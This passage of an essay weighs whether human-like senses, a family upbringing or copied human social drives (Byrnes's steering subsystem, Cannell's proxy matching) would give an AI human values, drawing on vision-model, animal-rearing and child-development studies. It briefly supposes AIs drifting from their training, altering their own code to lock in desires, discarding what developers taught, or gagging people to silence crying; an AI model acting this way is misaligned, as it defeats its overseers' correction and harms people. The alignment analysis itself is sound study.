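Koepke and colleagues describe the result using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as an organism perceives it. Text and images give models overlapping *Umwelten* that share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This is the strongest evidence here for the sensory version. A system that learned about cars only from text will know what a car is, but never having seen one will affect which cars it treats as most alike. Huh and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that different sensors might limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

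Researchers still dispute how much models converge in overall structure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that bigger networks can look more similar by chance, because they have longer vectors and more layers to search for a match. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed at about 0.85 for near neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) replied that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers.

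*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864 on one measure) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained networks have had no experience, so their similarity must come from how engineers build them. Agreement between trained networks is therefore weak evidence that a brain and a network would agree after the same experience.

### Comparing networks with people

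In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) showed 473 participants sets of three images, asked which was the odd one out, and compared their answers with those of vision models. When the images came from three quite different categories, a participant agreed with the majority of the others about 62 per cent of the time. A network trained to label images agreed with the majority only 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background.

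Another network in the study had the same type of architecture and learned from the same collection of images, but without labels. It agreed with people 52 per cent of the time. Changing the training objective moved the result by 16 percentage points, so similar inputs don't guarantee similar concepts, even when the architecture is held fixed.

More natural inputs do not clearly help either. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection designed to produce more human-like perception, with networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection. They conclude that the Ecoset networks matched people worse in most settings, but in their figures each group matched people better in six of twelve comparisons. The test images also came from ImageNet, which may have favoured the networks trained on it.

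Training on human judgements helped most. The researchers first adjusted a large vision model to predict people's odd-one-out choices, which raised its accuracy on an existing set of judgements from 44 to 62 per cent. The highest achievable accuracy was about 67 per cent, because people disagreed with each other. The researchers then used this model to label many new image triplets and trained other networks on those labels. On images from different categories, those networks now agreed with the majority 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more often than individual participants did.

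Although this brings networks closer to people, it weakens the case for the sensory version. Developers got human-like concepts by training networks to copy what people say about pictures, without giving them artificial eyes or a childhood. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that handles images and text, reached 61 per cent without this extra training, perhaps because text already contains so many human comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity judgements depend on context and may vary between cultures, so there is no single human standard to match.

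### Would shared concepts make an AI easier to understand?

The same experiments give some support to the claim about understanding. After the networks were trained on human judgements, their uncertainty matched human uncertainty more closely. On images from different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Someone working with such a system would have a better idea of when to distrust its answers.

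The networks also improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from one labelled image per category. People often explain what they mean by pointing to an example, which works only if the listener generalises from it as intended. If someone points to a lizard to explain "animal", a network that groups lizards with fruit is likely to learn the wrong category.

But this evidence falls short of alephwyr's hope that matched senses would solve, or at least greatly reduce, the problem of interpreting an AI. To predict what a system will do, people need to know how it uses its concepts as well as which ones it has. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and much less so in the later steps that lead to a decision.

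Broad agreement can also hide differences in detail. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child who used the word "look" freely. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands. Sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads instead. To her, "look" meant something like "explore by touch." Her family could work this out because they knew she was blind and could watch what she did. Developers may not know which of an AI's concepts differ from theirs until the difference affects something important.

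### Would it care about the same things?

The network trained on a child's recordings learned to match the word "ball" to pictures of balls, but it did not learn to want a ball. Its training loss measured only how well words and frames matched, so more hours of video would have improved the matching without making the network any more interested in playing. The child, who saw the same balls, wanted them because of something the recordings do not contain.

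Human cases show more directly that people can develop human values without all the human senses. People who are blind from birth lack what is, for most people, the richest source of information about the world, yet they form friendships, feel guilt and disagree about politics much as sighted people do. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, became a writer and campaigned for women's suffrage and workers' rights. Laura Bridgman, who became deafblind at two, also lost most of her sense of smell and taste, but she still formed strong attachments to her teachers.

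Keller and Bridgman had both seen and heard for a while as infants, which may have mattered. People who are deafblind from birth would provide a cleaner test, but the causes of their deafblindness often affect the brain as well. Keller and Bridgman could also still feel warmth, hunger, pain and another person's touch, which are probably the signals most closely tied to innate drives. So these cases show that values can develop without sight and hearing in a person who has human drives and people to care for her, but they are not evidence about a mind with no bodily sensation.

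In her autobiography, Keller recalls smashing a doll at the age of six and feeling neither sorrow nor regret. Later that day, her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, and Keller understood that things have names. When she came back to the broken doll, she cried and, as she remembered it, felt repentance for the first time. Her senses had not changed between breaking the doll and regretting it. An adult's memory of one day in childhood is weak evidence, but it suggests that the missing conditions were language and company.

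People with strongly psychopathic traits can usually see and hear normally, but they lack ordinary concern for others. They know that a crying child is unhappy, yet the child's distress affects them little. This lack of concern appears to be partly inherited. These people also have human brains and usually a human upbringing, so they resemble a typical person far more closely than an AI with human-like sensors would.

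Defenders of the sensory version can rightly say that shared concepts are necessary for shared values, since nobody can care about fairness without some concept of it. But shared concepts aren't sufficient, because a torturer and a nurse both need the concept of pain. Even someone who expects AI and human minds to converge very strongly need not conclude that an AI with our concepts will care about the same things. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell predicts that advanced AI will be familiar rather than alien, because efficient learners converge on similar designs and AI will grow up immersed in human culture. He still regards the balance between an agent's selfish goals and its concern for others as the central difficulty, and proposes using his simboxes to search for altruistic designs.

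Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain and can say where it is, but it does not bother them, and some smile when a doctor pricks them. If people can feel pain without finding it unpleasant, then a sensor that sends an AI the same signals as burnt skin would not by itself make burns bad for the AI, and its reward function would have to penalize them.

Human-like senses would help developers who already had such a reward function. A drive that responds to crying needs a way to detect crying, and one that responds to a friendly touch needs something like skin. If the drive was modelled on a human one, human-like signals would make it more likely to respond in the right situations. An AI with the senses but not the drive might become very good at recognising when a person is frightened, yet have no preference about whether the fear stops.

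## Would a human upbringing be enough?

An AI with human-like senses could observe a family, but a child in that family also gets attention, comfort and correction from people who respond to what it does. The upbringing version of the proposal would give an AI the same treatment. Its developers might place it in a robot body in a real household, or build a simulated household for it. Many people have had this idea independently, because most people who grow up in a family come to care about others.

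### The detached lever

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) is named after a science-fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He removes the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they hope to make an AI kind by giving it kind parents.

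Yudkowsky's argument starts from biology. One animal might grow a thick coat in any weather, while another grows it only in the cold. Both need genes for the coat, but the second also needs genes for a sensor that detects cold and for a link between the sensor and the coat. Someone who sees the second animal grow fur after it is moved to a cold place may think the cold alone caused it, but this animal had to inherit more than the first. He applies the same reasoning to culture. Children absorb it because they inherit something that responds to it, and a lizard sent to college would learn nothing because it lacks that inheritance.

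Children's inherited response to what they see and hear isn't always to copy it. Children who grow up hearing an improvised mixture of languages, with no consistent grammar, turn it into a creole that has one. Soviet schools and posters failed to produce perfectly selfless workers because no known childhood makes human children that selfless.

Without this machinery, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood. People overlook the machinery because it is hidden and nearly everyone has it. Parents visibly differ, so people naturally attribute differences between children to their parents. Yudkowsky adds that programming an AI to be kind outright would be easier than programming it to become kind if raised well, so a team that can't do the first can't do the second. Copying some human responses, such as resentment at low status, would also be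 dangerous.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment in which it grew up. Yudkowsky replied that it would depend on the environment in whatever way its programmers had arranged. Both are right. In the notation used earlier, *V* = *f*(*A*, *R*, *E*, ε), the environment *E* affects the values *V*, and the architecture *A* and reward function *R* determine what a change in *E* will do.

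Parts of the argument are dated. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing each response by hand, but today's networks learn theirs in training. The premise about complexity also has exceptions. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that does the same but refuses to multiply 6 by 13. Similarly, a genome might need fewer instructions to build a general language learner than to store all of English, so sensitivity to the environment can require little complexity.

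However, Yudkowsky's conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that becoming kind requires some mechanism beyond those needed to learn about kindness. One way to test this is to raise different kinds of learners in the same home.

### Apes in human homes

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her with their ten-month-old son Donald. According to Science News' *From the August 26, 1933, issue*, they reasoned that if training and human company make people human, then an ape given a baby's bed, clothes and affection should become "humanized". The Kelloggs treated the two alike for nine months. They also tested both for 12 hours a day on memory, reflexes, obedience, reactions to tickling and much else, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They described the experiment in *The Ape and the Child* (1933).

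At first, Gua learned some skills sooner than Donald, including using a spoon, opening a door and responding to spoken commands, as National Geographic's *Meet Tatu and Loulis* recounts. But she did not learn to speak. When the Kelloggs tried to teach her "papa", she watched their faces with curiosity but never tried to imitate the sound, according to *How Animals Communicate*. Donald could not say it yet either, but unlike Gua, he babbled.

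Accounts differ on why the experiment ended. National Geographic says the Kelloggs gave up once Donald had begun to speak and Gua had not. Time's *Science: Babe & Ape* (1933) says they stopped because they had proved their point, since Gua had behaved like a child except where her body and brain prevented it. That exception is most of what Yudkowsky's argument requires, and it could be much larger for an AI.

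Later attempts lasted longer. Keith and Catherine Hayes took in a chimpanzee called Viki a few days after her birth and kept her for six years. They taught her to say "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up" by shaping her lips with their hands and rewarding her for getting closer to the right sound, but she was often inaudible and used the words for the wrong things. Joni, a chimpanzee whom Nadezhda Kohts raised from 1913 to 1916 without speech training, made at least 25 sounds but never tried to copy a human voice. Kohts later found that he played and expressed emotions in many of the same ways as her son.

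Speech was partly the wrong test, because a chimpanzee's vocal anatomy is poorly suited to speaking. From 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner had much more success teaching a chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language. Nim, another chimpanzee, lived in a human home from the age of two weeks and also learned signs, but researchers who analysed his combinations of signs found no evidence of grammar. Signing revealed abilities that speech had hidden, but a chimpanzee raised around human language still learned less of it than a child does.

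A more serious limitation of these experiments is that the researchers mostly measured language and skill, so they learned little about whether the apes cared about anyone's welfare. The anecdotes about this are mixed. Lucy, whom a couple in Oklahoma raised as their child, hugged her caretaker and reared a cat. Travis, who grew up in a home in Connecticut, mauled a friend of his owner in 2009. Byrnes alludes to such attacks when he argues that a loving family isn't enough, but a few famous cases can't show how such an upbringing usually turns out.

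### Wolf pups and dog pups

Wolves and dogs make a better comparison. They are close relatives with similar bodies, and researchers can test dozens of them. Dogs' ancestors lived with people for thousands of generations, so differences that remain after a similar upbringing may reflect that history.

In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues published a study comparing 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies that had more contact with people. Carers began hand-raising the wolves at 10 or 11 days old and stayed with three-quarters of them around the clock. Until about eight weeks old, the dogs lived with their litters and saw people mainly during short caretaking tasks. They then moved in with families. In the main tests, a person showed which of two bowls held food by pointing or using a marker. The dogs followed these gestures better than the wolves and were about 30 times as likely to approach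 a stranger. The researchers concluded that domestication had given dogs an early-developing ability to communicate with people.

Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022) reanalysed the results in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences* and disagreed. When they analysed dogs still living with their litters separately from those that had moved to families, only the family dogs followed pointing significantly better than the wolves. A puppy's willingness to approach a stranger also predicted its success about as well as its species did. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the two explanations scored 404.25 and 404.75, too close to choose between them.

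In *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (2023), Salomons, Smith and colleagues objected that this reanalysis compared the youngest dogs with wolves of all ages. They instead compared those dogs with wolves of a similar age, and with an equal number of older wolves. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Puppies | Correct with pointing | Correct with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 13 dogs still with their litters, average age 7.6 weeks | 70.5% | 85.9% |
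| 5 wolves aged nine weeks or less | 60% | 56.7% |
| 13 wolves aged 12 weeks | 57.7% | 56.4% |

The gap with the marker is large, but with pointing, the difference between the dogs and the older wolves was only just significant (p = 0.048, on a test for a difference in one direction). Five young wolves are also too few for a firm conclusion. Salomons and colleagues note that the two bowls were equally far from the experimenter, so boldness alone would not lead a puppy to the right one. But they accept that their data cannot separate the effect of species from the effect of willingness to approach.

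Upbringing clearly affects this skill. *The Indispensable Dog* cites studies in which hand-reared wolves followed pointing. In other studies it cites, they cooperated with a person as well as dogs did on a task that required both partners to pull a string at the same time. Pet dogs follow pointing better than other dogs do.

The difference in temperament is harder to explain by upbringing. Salomons and her team tried to test 49 wolves but had to give up on 12 because they were too nervous around unfamiliar people, despite all their human contact. Hansen Wheat and colleagues, who doubt that dogs have any special skill, agree that hand-raised wolves remain fearful of strangers. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009) found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact and struggled more with their handler, and that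 wolf pups bit her more. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* summarises other studies in which dogs looked at people more than identically raised wolves of the same age did.

On this evidence, upbringing does more to teach an animal how to work with people than to make it comfortable with people in general. The wolves did not trust strangers as they trusted the people who raised them. An AI attached to its human parents might likewise care very little about everyone else.

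### The same species in different homes

Human children provide the reverse test, in which the learner stays roughly the same and the home changes. When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, many thousands of children were living in state institutions where they had little to eat and few adults held or talked to them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children whom British families then adopted. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as other adopted children. Many who had spent longer there had lasting difficulties, such as inattention and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, but about a fifth had no such problems at any stage.

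The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides stronger causal evidence because its researchers randomly assigned 136 children from institutions to foster care or usual care. The foster children gained in IQ and were more likely to form secure attachments. By about age 12, the boys in the foster group also had fewer callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings. Care in early childhood therefore seems to affect how much a person later cares about others.

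Twin studies seem at first to point the other way. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If a trait's correlation is *c*ᵢ between identical twins and *c*ₙ between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of its heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, is

*h*² = 2(*c*ᵢ − *c*ₙ).

For example, correlations of 0.7 and 0.4 would give a heritability of 0.6. In a large British study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) attributed about two-thirds of the gap between highly callous children and the rest to genes, and found that the twins' shared home had little effect. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied adopted children and found that antisocial behaviour in a biological mother predicted callous behaviour in a child she had not raised. But this inherited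 risk mattered less when the adoptive mother often praised the child.

A crude model shows how these findings fit with those from Romania. Let *d* be the strength of a child's social drives and *q* the quality of its care, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that its concern for others is

*v* = *d* × *q*.

If *d* ranges from 0.2 to 1 in a population but nearly every home has a *q* between 0.9 and 1, most of the variation in *v* comes from *d*, and a twin study would find high heritability. A child with *d* = 1 and *q* = 0.1 would still have a *v* of only 0.1. The children who recovered from institutions show that poor care does less harm than this model implies. But heritability depends on the range of homes in a study, so a high figure doesn't show that care is unimportant. In the model, a learner with *d* = 0 has a *v* of 0 even in the best home.

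Upbringing also affects what people think is right. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) had people in 15 small-scale societies play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Local customs and ways of making a living explain these differences better than genes do.

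So tolerable care seems close to a necessary condition for ordinary human concern, and culture strongly influences the form that concern takes. Developers who already have an AI with something like human social drives could therefore have real influence over it through its upbringing. But every child in these studies had a human brain, so the studies cannot show what a good home would do for a learner without one.

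### Does nurture outweigh nature for an AI?

Viteri, who argued that capable minds will tend to resemble each other, has a second reason to expect nurture to matter more. The computer scientist Richard Sutton observed, in what he called the "bitter lesson", that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on knowledge researchers build in. Viteri takes this to mean that a person, too, is best described by computing power and training data. He concludes that alignment researchers should be good parents, who find out what tends to make people kind, joyful and wise and adapt it for transformers.

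But the bitter lesson is about ability. In chess, more computation led to better play, and the researchers had fixed the goal in advance. It doesn't follow that a system will acquire good goals from its data.

Byrnes mainly objected that Viteri had not specified the AI. Surroundings become training data only when someone decides how to turn situations into losses or rewards. Byrnes imagined a chess program in a robot body that wanders around a family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Its childhood would be nothing like that of the children who live there. Viteri's imagined AI "has to" learn to play well with its peers, whereas most human children play because they want to. The AI would have a human-like childhood only if its programmers had already given it a human-like drive to play.

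Viteri answered that a drive to play might not be necessary, because an AI that learns by predicting what comes next would find it useful to play with others in the same environment. Byrnes replied that an AI trained only to predict video of a household would say "I'm hungry" when a person in the video was likely to say it. It would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal would not help it predict the video.

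Viteri also proposed a "kindergarten phase", in which several language models exchange messages while each learns to predict text. If a model sent dishonest or useless messages, the others would stop communicating with it and it would lose information it needed. This might well encourage honesty while the models depended on one another, but the incentive would disappear once one of them no longer needed the rest. Byrnes also pointed out that the high-functioning sociopaths he had known communicated as much as anyone.

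Viteri conceded that programmers have to build something in, but thinks a little could be enough. Byrnes has the stronger argument on whether nurture alone would work. Neither of them offered an experiment, which is what it would take to find out how much developers would have to build in.

### After childhood

Byrnes does think upbringing matters. In his view, appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience would produce an AI with prosocial values. Jilk and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2017, in which developers would first work out the human social drives and install them in the AI, and a loving family would then raise it.

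Byrnes expects that growing up in a loving family would probably give the AI the life experience it needs, but he doubts this is practical. If a brain-like AI ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could live through the equivalent of 20 years in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of real-time contact with people, those hours would take about 30 weeks without a break. Teams that skipped this step would have a strong competitive advantage. Byrnes suggests the AI might instead learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in videos that developers could speed up.

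Byrnes also warns that an AI which keeps learning may drift away from its childhood. Parents often succeed in shaping a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but after years of adult life in a distant city, other habits and beliefs may suit the child better. An AI free in the real world would likewise tend to settle into whatever suited its drives and its new surroundings. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a starting point, that developers "mostly forget about the childhood environment". He adds that childhood could still matter because the drift takes time, and before it was complete an AI might do something irreversible or alter its own code to lock in the desires it grew up with.

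Some people who work on alignment see continual learning as part of the solution. They describe parents' use of rewards and punishments to teach a toddler not to hit as exogenous alignment, which works because children want their parents to love them and their friends to like them. Adults mostly regulate their own behaviour through fear, shame and guilt, which is endogenous alignment. On this view, today's AI training is a weak kind of exogenous alignment, because it gives the system no motive to stay aligned. An AI would need such a motive, and it would also have to keep learning, because guilt can improve its later behaviour only if it learns from that guilt.

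These two views of continual learning are compatible. An AI with the right social drives could use continual learning to correct itself, while one without them could use it to discard what its makers taught it. Even in people, social drives don't reliably lead to self-correction, since someone who feels ashamed may hide what they did.

### What caregivers do

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks alignment researchers should study the people who raise children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she points out that parents, grandparents and teachers have always had to produce intelligent, autonomous beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Each generation faces somewhat different circumstances, so exact copies of its parents would do badly. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected period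 in which to experiment. People often have contradictory goals and don't know what they want, so an AI that could only carry out their stated goals might serve them poorly.

The freedom to reject inherited values is less reassuring in an AI much more powerful than the people who raised it. A daughter who abandons her family's religion lives among people who are about as capable as she is and can stop her if she becomes dangerous. Gopnik says only that children's goals have served the human community by and large, "at least, so far".

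Gopnik's distinction between care and contract may be more useful. Many moral theories assume that independent people trade concessions for mutual benefit. A father caring for a helpless infant instead extends his own interests to include the infant's. People would need this kind of concern from an AI they could neither punish nor repay.

But in Gopnik's example, the father has this concern and the infant only receives it. An AI in the infant's place would see a lot of care but might not learn to provide any. Developers could give it practice by having it look after something weaker, as older children in many societies look after younger ones. Those children, though, usually find a baby's crying hard to bear before anyone teaches them what to do about it, and an AI might not start with that reaction.

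## Could human innate drives be built into an AI's reward function?

Developers could try to write that reaction into the reward function. Byrnes considers the reward function the most important thing developers can choose for an AI that learns the way a brain does. The human reward function leads to compassion at least some of the time, so he wants to find out how and adapt the mechanism. This is difficult because a reward function is a fixed rule, while much of what people care about, such as a friend's health, involves concepts they learn after birth.

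### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out random, so its outputs are useless at first and gradually improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs routines that the genome specifies, such as raising goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's does not, though their cortexes learn in roughly similar ways.

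Each part receives its own sensory input. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is usually a bird. A visual area in the mouse's brainstem detects the shape and makes the mouse run. The genome could not have used the visual cortex for this, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience, so nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent an expanding dark shape.

Few neuroscientists doubt that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, fear and mating, but the rest of the theory is less widely accepted. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk says that mice also have a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant. It cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most evolved, species-specific instructions were located there. However, these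 regions also control breathing and body temperature, so their variety of cell types is weak evidence that they teach the cortex. The essay itself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The most disputed claim is that the cortex learns everything from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists dispute it, as do many philosophers and cognitive scientists who believe people have innate mechanisms for language, understanding other minds and absorbing culture. Some readers are also reminded of the triune brain theory, a discredited idea that evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that account and holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

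Developers may not need this dispute to be resolved. Whether or not infants have innate concepts, an artificial network that starts with random weights has none, so developers would have to connect its reward function to concepts it has not learned yet.

### How can a fixed rule respond to a learned concept?

Suppose Ana gets a text message saying that her friend Tom has broken his leg, and she is immediately upset. An innate circuit might respond to a scream, but the message is just black marks on a screen, and her genome contains nothing about Tom or telephones. The message upsets her only because she can read, knows what a broken leg is and remembers who Tom is.

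This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of making a fixed, innate circuit respond to a concept that the learner forms only later and without a label. Ana's cortex stores her knowledge as an enormous number of patterns. One of them represents Tom being hurt, but nothing labels it that way, and the corresponding neurons in her sister's brain might represent a recipe.

Artificial networks show why a fixed wire would not work. Let a layer of the network turn an input *x* into σ(*W*₁*x*), where σ acts on each unit separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by *W*₂. If *P* is a matrix that shuffles the units, then

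*W*₂*P*ᵀ σ(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*).

The shuffled network gives the same outputs, but its units are in different places. Even a layer of ten units has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights help determine which one training produces. A programmer who decided before training that unit 7 should trigger distress would not know what unit 7 was going to represent.

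Knowing roughly where in the brain a concept will form would help only a little. Byrnes points out that hearing that Xiu finds you attractive is very different from hearing that Fang does, yet the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data. An innate circuit that responded to the whole region would react to both the same way.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that to specify a fear of death directly, the genome would have to locate the concept of death inside a brain that had not yet learned it. He thinks the genome more plausibly specifies simple things, such as rewards tied to the senses, and people develop values from these through learning. If so, developers might have fairly little to copy, though the same rewards could still produce other values in an AI with a different inductive bias.

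### From a face detector to sympathy

Byrnes agrees that genes cannot specify such values directly, but he thinks innate circuits can respond indirectly to another person's feelings. He describes the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and Ana's case illustrates how it would work.

The route starts with crude detectors in Ana's brainstem, which respond from birth to faces, human voices, the way humans walk and soft touch. In Byrnes's account, each of these can switch on a single signal that another person is present. The signal works only when someone is there to see, hear or touch, so by itself it can't respond to a text message.

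A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, then extends it. The circuit receives the current activity of the cortex, *x*, and learns to predict whether the person signal, *y*, will switch on. In the simplest form of such a learner, the prediction is *p* = σ(*w*·*x*), where σ now squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At each moment the weights *w* change by η(*y* − *p*)*x*. Patterns that were active when Tom walked into the room gain weight, wherever in the cortex they are. Eventually the thought of Tom alone produces a high *p*, and the brainstem reacts as though it had detected him. Byrnes gives the same explanation for why people shudder when told there is a spider behind them.

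The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If Ana is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor, the active patterns are about the concert. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brainstem first shifts her attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees.

Detecting Tom's feelings takes one more step. Another predictor has learned from Ana's own injuries which patterns in her cortex accompany pain. When the person signal switches on, her cortex briefly stops attending to her own body. Its model of bodily feelings then shifts to fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom and his leg. This activates the patterns for pain, and the predictor responds to them. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats this as Tom's pain, not hers. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

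The pain predictor must not learn during that fraction of a second. Ana's own leg is fine, so thoughts of Tom's pain are not followed by pain in her body. If the predictor kept learning, ordinary error correction would gradually stop it from responding to those thoughts, and Ana would lose her sympathy.

How Ana reacts depends on two other signals. One represents whether she sees Tom as a friend or an enemy, and the other, arousal, represents how much is at stake for her. Leaving out many complications, her reward is

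*r* = *C* × *A* × *F* × *P*,

where *C* is 1 if the person signal is on and 0 if it is off, *A* is arousal, *F* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *P* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If Tom's accident makes *P* = −0.8 and *A* = 0.5, Ana's reward is −0.4. If he were her enemy it would be +0.4, and she would enjoy the news. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

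An innate drive of this kind can respond only to feelings. The steering subsystem has signals for pain and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so Ana has no innate reaction when Tom sees a saxophone unless the sight makes him feel something.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the brief reading of someone else's feelings, and much less confident about the compassion/spite circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the person signal. He guesses it is in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output. Studies show rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, but he admits the rats might simply find a happy squeak rewarding. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he revised that May, still offers only a sketch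 of an answer.

### Matching a crude circuit to a learned one

Cannell starts from the same problem in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He thinks an AI raised among other agents will learn what they want anyway, because it has to predict them. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the AI's own motivation, because the relevant neurons could be anywhere among billions and may take years to develop. He calls his solution correlation-guided proxy matching.

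On this account, Ana is born with a crude circuit that responds to signs of distress, such as crying. Her cortex develops thousands of other circuits as she learns. During a critical period, the innate circuit connects to the learned circuit whose activity correlates most strongly with its own. The learned circuit then controls the drive and keeps improving, until a text message can upset Ana as much as a cry. Cannell sees evidence for this in imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to whatever it follows soon after hatching. A gosling that meets a person first may follow the person instead of a goose.

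The match with the highest correlation may not be the one developers want. Imagine 100 moments, in 20 of which the innate circuit detects crying. One of the learner's circuits represents the sound of crying and fires in exactly those 20 moments. Another represents someone being hurt and fires in 18 of them, plus 10 silent ones. The first has a correlation of 1 with the innate circuit, and the second only about 0.69. The drive would therefore connect to the sound, and the AI would be motivated to reduce the sound of crying, which it could do by gagging people.

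Evolution might avoid this by timing the match well or by using several proxies at once. Cannell suggests that developers could take a shortcut by raising some agents in a simulated world and using tools that inspect networks to find the circuit representing what other agents want. They would then strip this circuit down and install it in a new generation of agents as the innate proxy. This would be far better than a crying detector because it would already represent what others want, but the developers would have to identify the circuit correctly.

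Both solutions use something crude and innate to train something sophisticated. For Byrnes, the innate detectors indicate only that a person is present, and the content of Ana's sympathy comes from her own experience of pain. An AI built this way would need human-like feelings or a substitute for them. Cannell's AI would not need to have suffered, but it would need a proxy for each thing its developers wanted it to care about. The two designs would also make an AI care about different things. Byrnes's circuit responds to how people seem to feel, while Cannell wants the AI to pursue what others want, or to increase their power to get it, which he calls empowerment.

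The solutions also differ in when learning stops. Cannell's match happens in one period of development, and an AI that had learned the wrong things by then might care about the wrong things permanently. Byrnes's predictors can keep changing throughout life. He worries that an AI's reactions would keep adjusting to whatever signal corrects them, even when that signal is mistaken. But if developers froze the reactions, the AI might have no suitable reaction to technologies and ideas that came later. He finds both options hard to accept and has not settled on one.

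### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's circuit has two main effects between friends, which he named in 2025. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for people when their friends feel good and unpleasant when their friends feel bad. Approval Reward makes it pleasant for people when their friends feel good about them and unpleasant when their friends feel bad about them.

A single circuit can do both because it is most active when Ana reacts strongly to someone, such as when they look her in the eye or call her name. That person is usually thinking about her at the time, so the feelings she picks up are mostly about her, and she learns to want them to be good. On this theory, someone who barely noticed people across the street but reacted strongly to eye contact would care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Comparing people whose arousal is generally low with others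 could test this, but Byrnes says he has not checked.

Approval Reward eventually responds to imagined observers as well. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* gives the example of someone saving money for a car. Byrnes thinks they already enjoy the pride of having a sensible plan that their friends would admire, although they seem to be accepting something unpleasant now for a reward in three months. He also attributes much of morality to Approval Reward, including the pride people take in following rules when nobody is watching.

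Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button each time a robot appeared to follow the rules, the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following them. Approval Reward also depends on what a person is thinking, so Ana can feel ashamed of a plan she has told nobody about. Byrnes expects AIs trained by reinforcement learning will have nothing like it unless programmers put it into the reward function, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

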